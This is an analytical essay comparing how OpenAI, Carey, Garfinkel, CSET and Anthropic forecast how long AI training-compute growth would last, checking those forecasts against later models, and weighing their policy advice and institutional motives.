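In OpenAI's 2018 post, Amodei and Hernandez cautioned against being confident that compute growth would stop soon, citing the long history of exponential trends in computing and the money available. They admitted that past trends could not show how long this one would last, but argued that even a reasonable chance of rapid progress made it urgent to address the safety and malicious use of AI.

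The 2019 addendum again put the burden of proof on predictions of a slowdown. Sastry and colleagues described themselves as "very uncertain" about future compute but still found it hard to be confident that the rapid growth would stop. Their new data covered 1959 to 2012, so the series still ended with AlphaGo Zero. According to Lyzhov's later count, the record for training compute was barely rising at the time. More recent data would have tested the forecast better than 50 years of older systems.

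Garfinkel argued that anyone who saw fast-rising inputs as a more hopeful sign in AI than in other sciences should give "clearly articulated and compelling reasons". He was responding partly to Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, who had used the compute trend to argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to outperform people at most economically valuable work, might be near.

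Garfinkel argued that to give an adequate reason, an optimist would have to estimate how much compute a system needs to match the human brain, show that developers will have that much before growth ends, and show that having it is nearly enough to build such a system. He thought it very difficult to make all three steps convincing. Even a successful argument would only bring the date forward, perhaps from ten years away to five. He added that OpenAI's data covered the best-funded projects, so the trend has little bearing on progress if progress depends more on the compute available to a typical talented researcher.

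A forum essay of March 2019, *On AI and Compute*, locates the disagreement with a simple equation:

capability = compute × algorithms

Garfinkel concludes that if AI systems used more compute than people expected, their algorithms must be worse than expected. This follows if people already knew how capable the systems were. If they had only a vague idea, they could raise their estimate of the systems' capability instead. The essay leans towards Garfinkel's view on this point but rejects his pessimism, because compute might pass the level of the human brain before the trend ends.

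Lohn and Musser accepted the burden of proof that OpenAI had placed on sceptics. They were very careful not to overstate costs, but did much less to test the growth rate, which matters more.

### How long the growth would last

Brockman made the boldest forecast. At a U.S. House hearing in June 2018, he described the 3.5-month doubling and said that OpenAI expected it "to continue for the next five years" with existing hardware technologies. He compared the growth in compute to a phone battery that had gone from lasting a day to lasting 800 years, and five years later would last 100 million years. That further increase is 125,000-fold, close to the 145,000-fold that the doubling time implies, so he clearly meant that compute would keep growing at the same rate.

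Starting from AlphaGo Zero, the forecast gives

1,860 petaFLOPS-days × 145,000 ≈ 270 million petaFLOPS-days

by June 2023. The largest known run at that date was GPT-4's, at about 243,000, so the forecast was too high by a factor of about 1,100. At the 2021 prices in the CSET brief, the run would have cost more than $120 billion.

Brockman's written statement, *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, was more careful. In it he also expected the trend to continue and mentioned more than 45 startups building AI hardware, but for the next five years he claimed only that current technology would allow "substantial increases in compute each year". This was roughly right. Training compute grew about 130-fold from AlphaGo Zero to GPT-4, or 2.7-fold a year, though nearly all of the increase came after 2019.

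Carey called the spoken forecast "bold" in a note to his calculation, which he published two weeks later. He based his starting cost of $10 million on two figures for AlphaGo Zero. DeepMind had reportedly spent $35 million on the hardware behind it, but also used that hardware for other projects. Renting the same computing from Google would have cost the public about $35 million, which Carey divided by ten to allow for Google's lower internal costs. Besides his limits for a private company and the US government, he considered how much longer the trend could last if specialised chips made compute another 1,000 times cheaper.

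The table compares the resulting dates with the other forecasts.

| Forecast | Spending limit | Time left for the trend | Implied end |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2018 | none specific | possibly "several more years" | no date |
| Brockman, spoken, June 2018 | none | at least 5 years | June 2023 or later |
| Carey, private company | $20 billion | 3.7 to 4.6 years | April 2022 to February 2023 |
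| Carey, US government | $200 billion | 4.9 to 6.0 years | May 2023 to July 2024 |
| Carey, US government with much cheaper chips | $200 billion | 8.2 to 10.2 years | October 2026 to September 2028 |
| Lohn and Musser, January 2022 | about $450 billion | 2 to 3 years at most | early 2025 at the latest |

Carey's calculation contains a small error. With a 3.5-month doubling time, compute takes 0.97 years to grow tenfold, but Carey's formula uses 0.97 as the number of tenfold increases per year, when the correct number is 1.03. With that correction, costs rise tenfold every 1.05 to 1.28 years instead of every 1.13 to 1.39. They then reach the government's limit after 4.5 to 5.5 years, about five months earlier, and the upper end of the full range falls from 10.2 to 9.3 years. The correction doesn't affect Carey's conclusion.

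In Anthropic's paper, Ganguli and colleagues predicted that more organisations would build "ever-larger models" over the next few years, but they gave no date for an end to the growth. They had counted nine language models or model families of GPT-3's scale announced since GPT-3, by developers in the United States, Britain, China, Israel and South Korea. Their forecast was less precise than CSET's but proved more useful, because it did not depend on how fast the models would grow.

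### What CSET added to Carey's calculation

Carey and CSET made the same core argument three and a half years apart and reached nearly the same end date. Carey projected that the trend would reach 1 percent of GDP by the middle of 2024 at the latest, and the line in the CSET brief crosses that level in the middle of 2024. Actual training runs had fallen far behind the trend by the time the brief came out, but Lohn and Musser kept the old growth rate, so their end date hardly differed from Carey's. Their endnotes cite neither Carey nor Garfinkel.

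Lohn and Musser added a good deal to Carey's analysis. They replaced Carey's rough estimate of one project's cost with a published rental price and put their calculations in a public code repository. They examined the supply of chips and the difficulty of coordinating them, neither of which Carey had considered. They also asked where progress would come from after rapid compute growth ended and how governments should respond.

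However, CSET dropped Carey's separate limit for private companies. All its benchmarks are public projects, although companies were training nearly all the largest models. The brief's projected costs reach Carey's $20 billion limit in July 2023, 15 months before they reach the Apollo benchmark. Even $20 billion is about 40 times the estimated cost of training Grok 4.

They also left out the second half of Carey's essay, which asks what the compute could do before the trend ended. One of its milestones is the compute needed to simulate a human brain for 18 years, as a rough stand-in for a childhood's learning. The median estimate is 10^18 operations a second:

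1,000 petaFLOPS × 18 × 365 days ≈ 6.6 million petaFLOPS-days

Carey expected the trend to reach this milestone within three and a half years, by January 2022. Grok 4 came close in July 2025, with 5.8 million petaFLOPS-days. The milestone is a weak guide to capability, since the estimates behind it range from 200 petaFLOPS-days to 70 trillion. Carey thought AGI might come before or after such thresholds.

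But the question matters for anyone using the brief. If the trend had continued until October 2024, the largest model would have used about 270,000 times as much compute as GPT-3, an increase nearly as large as the one between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero. A government could agree that growth had to end by then and still worry most about what happened before it did. OpenAI had centred its argument on that earlier period, while Carey had given equal weight to that period and to the end of growth.

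### What they asked governments to do

The advice differed less than the forecasts. OpenAI's most consistent request was for measurement of AI. A month before the compute analysis appeared, Clark (2018), in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, told a House subcommittee that measuring and forecasting AI was one of three areas to concentrate on, along with ethics and the workforce. In June, Brockman made measurement his main recommendation and said that shared measurement projects could be a first step toward international coordination.

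In the 2019 addendum, OpenAI asked policymakers to consider more funding for academic research, since some of it was becoming too expensive for universities. According to a footnote, OpenAI had already made this case to Congress and had proposed computing clusters where academics and companies could test AI safety together. *AI and efficiency* repeats the request, so that academics can reproduce and extend companies' work.

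Anthropic wanted governments to build national computing services for academics, such as the planned NAIRR. Lohn and Musser also supported the NAIRR but wanted it to put as much effort into training people as into providing compute. Anthropic's paper makes a similar point more briefly, noting that universities would have to find the money to hire and keep technical staff who might otherwise go to industry. The main difference is that Ganguli's team wanted academics to find the harms in large models and act as a counterweight to companies, whereas Lohn and Musser mostly wanted them to contribute to progress. Anthropic also asked for better tools to evaluate models, deliberate attempts to provoke harmful behaviour before release, and experiments with new forms of oversight, none of which depends on how long compute keeps growing.

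Brockman had anticipated CSET's main recommendation. When a member of Congress asked which countries led in AI, he answered that staying ahead was "really about the talent", and credited the United States with attracting people from many countries. He had just told the hearing to expect five more years of extraordinary compute growth, so the case for talent does not depend on predicting that this growth will slow.

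Thompson and colleagues addressed other researchers instead of governments. They called for far more efficient deep learning or a move to other methods, including ones that build in expert knowledge.

### Motive and purpose

Institutional interest may explain the difference in emphasis. OpenAI and Anthropic built large models and needed staff, money and computing power, which a forecast of continued growth would help them get. CSET sold no models, so predicting a slowdown would not hurt it.

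Some of the evidence fits the view that incentives shaped how the companies treated these limits. OpenAI's 2018 post ends with an invitation to apply for jobs, and Brockman made his strongest forecast to legislators. Hernandez had commented on both Carey's and Garfinkel's essays, so OpenAI knew about the cost objection by the summer of 2018, but neither the addendum nor *AI and efficiency* addresses it. Anthropic's paper discusses the incentives openly, describing large models as advertisements that help the organisations that build them recruit skilled researchers and sell other services.

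Other evidence counts against it. OpenAI published its methods and the cost limit together, and listed important results that had needed little compute. It was still a nonprofit when it sent Brockman to Congress. Both companies asked for public money to go to universities, where researchers could check and criticise their work. *AI and efficiency*, which CSET later cited, strengthened the case for algorithms. Much of what the companies forecast was also a warning, since rapid growth in capability was their reason to work on safety sooner.

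CSET had interests of its own. Lohn and Musser support their recommendation on talent by citing seven earlier CSET publications on education, immigration and the AI workforce. A think tank that had spent three years on these subjects might readily see a compute problem as a reason to focus on them. But CSET's founding grant came from a programme concerned with the risks of advanced AI, and a forecast of slower compute growth does little to make those risks seem urgent.

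The people involved were also too closely connected to divide simply into companies and outsiders. Sastry, who had helped write OpenAI's addendum, and Kaplan, a co-author of Anthropic's paper, both commented on the CSET brief. Helen Toner of CSET gave feedback on Anthropic's paper, and CSET's website hosts an OpenAI employee's testimony to the House science committee. Each side had heard the other's case, though commenting on a draft does not mean agreeing with it.

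The two organizations' different purposes explain more of the pattern. OpenAI asked whether governments should prepare for very capable systems. Preparation takes years, so even a modest chance that growth continues is a good reason to start. CSET asked how governments should divide their support between compute and people, a decision that depends more on the most likely course of events than on the most dangerous one. OpenAI and CSET could therefore have reached different conclusions even if they agreed on every probability.

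Their purposes don't excuse the errors, though. Brockman gave Congress a forecast for the whole trend, even though his written argument depended only on continued growth. Lohn and Musser needed evidence about the most likely growth rate but used the fastest one available.

Kaplan's later position is hard to explain by company interest alone. In December 2026 he credited algorithms with most of the recent progress in capabilities, while Anthropic was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute. A company that promoted compute only because it bought so much of it would have little reason to publish that, though it might have a different reason if it expected governments to regulate models by their training compute.
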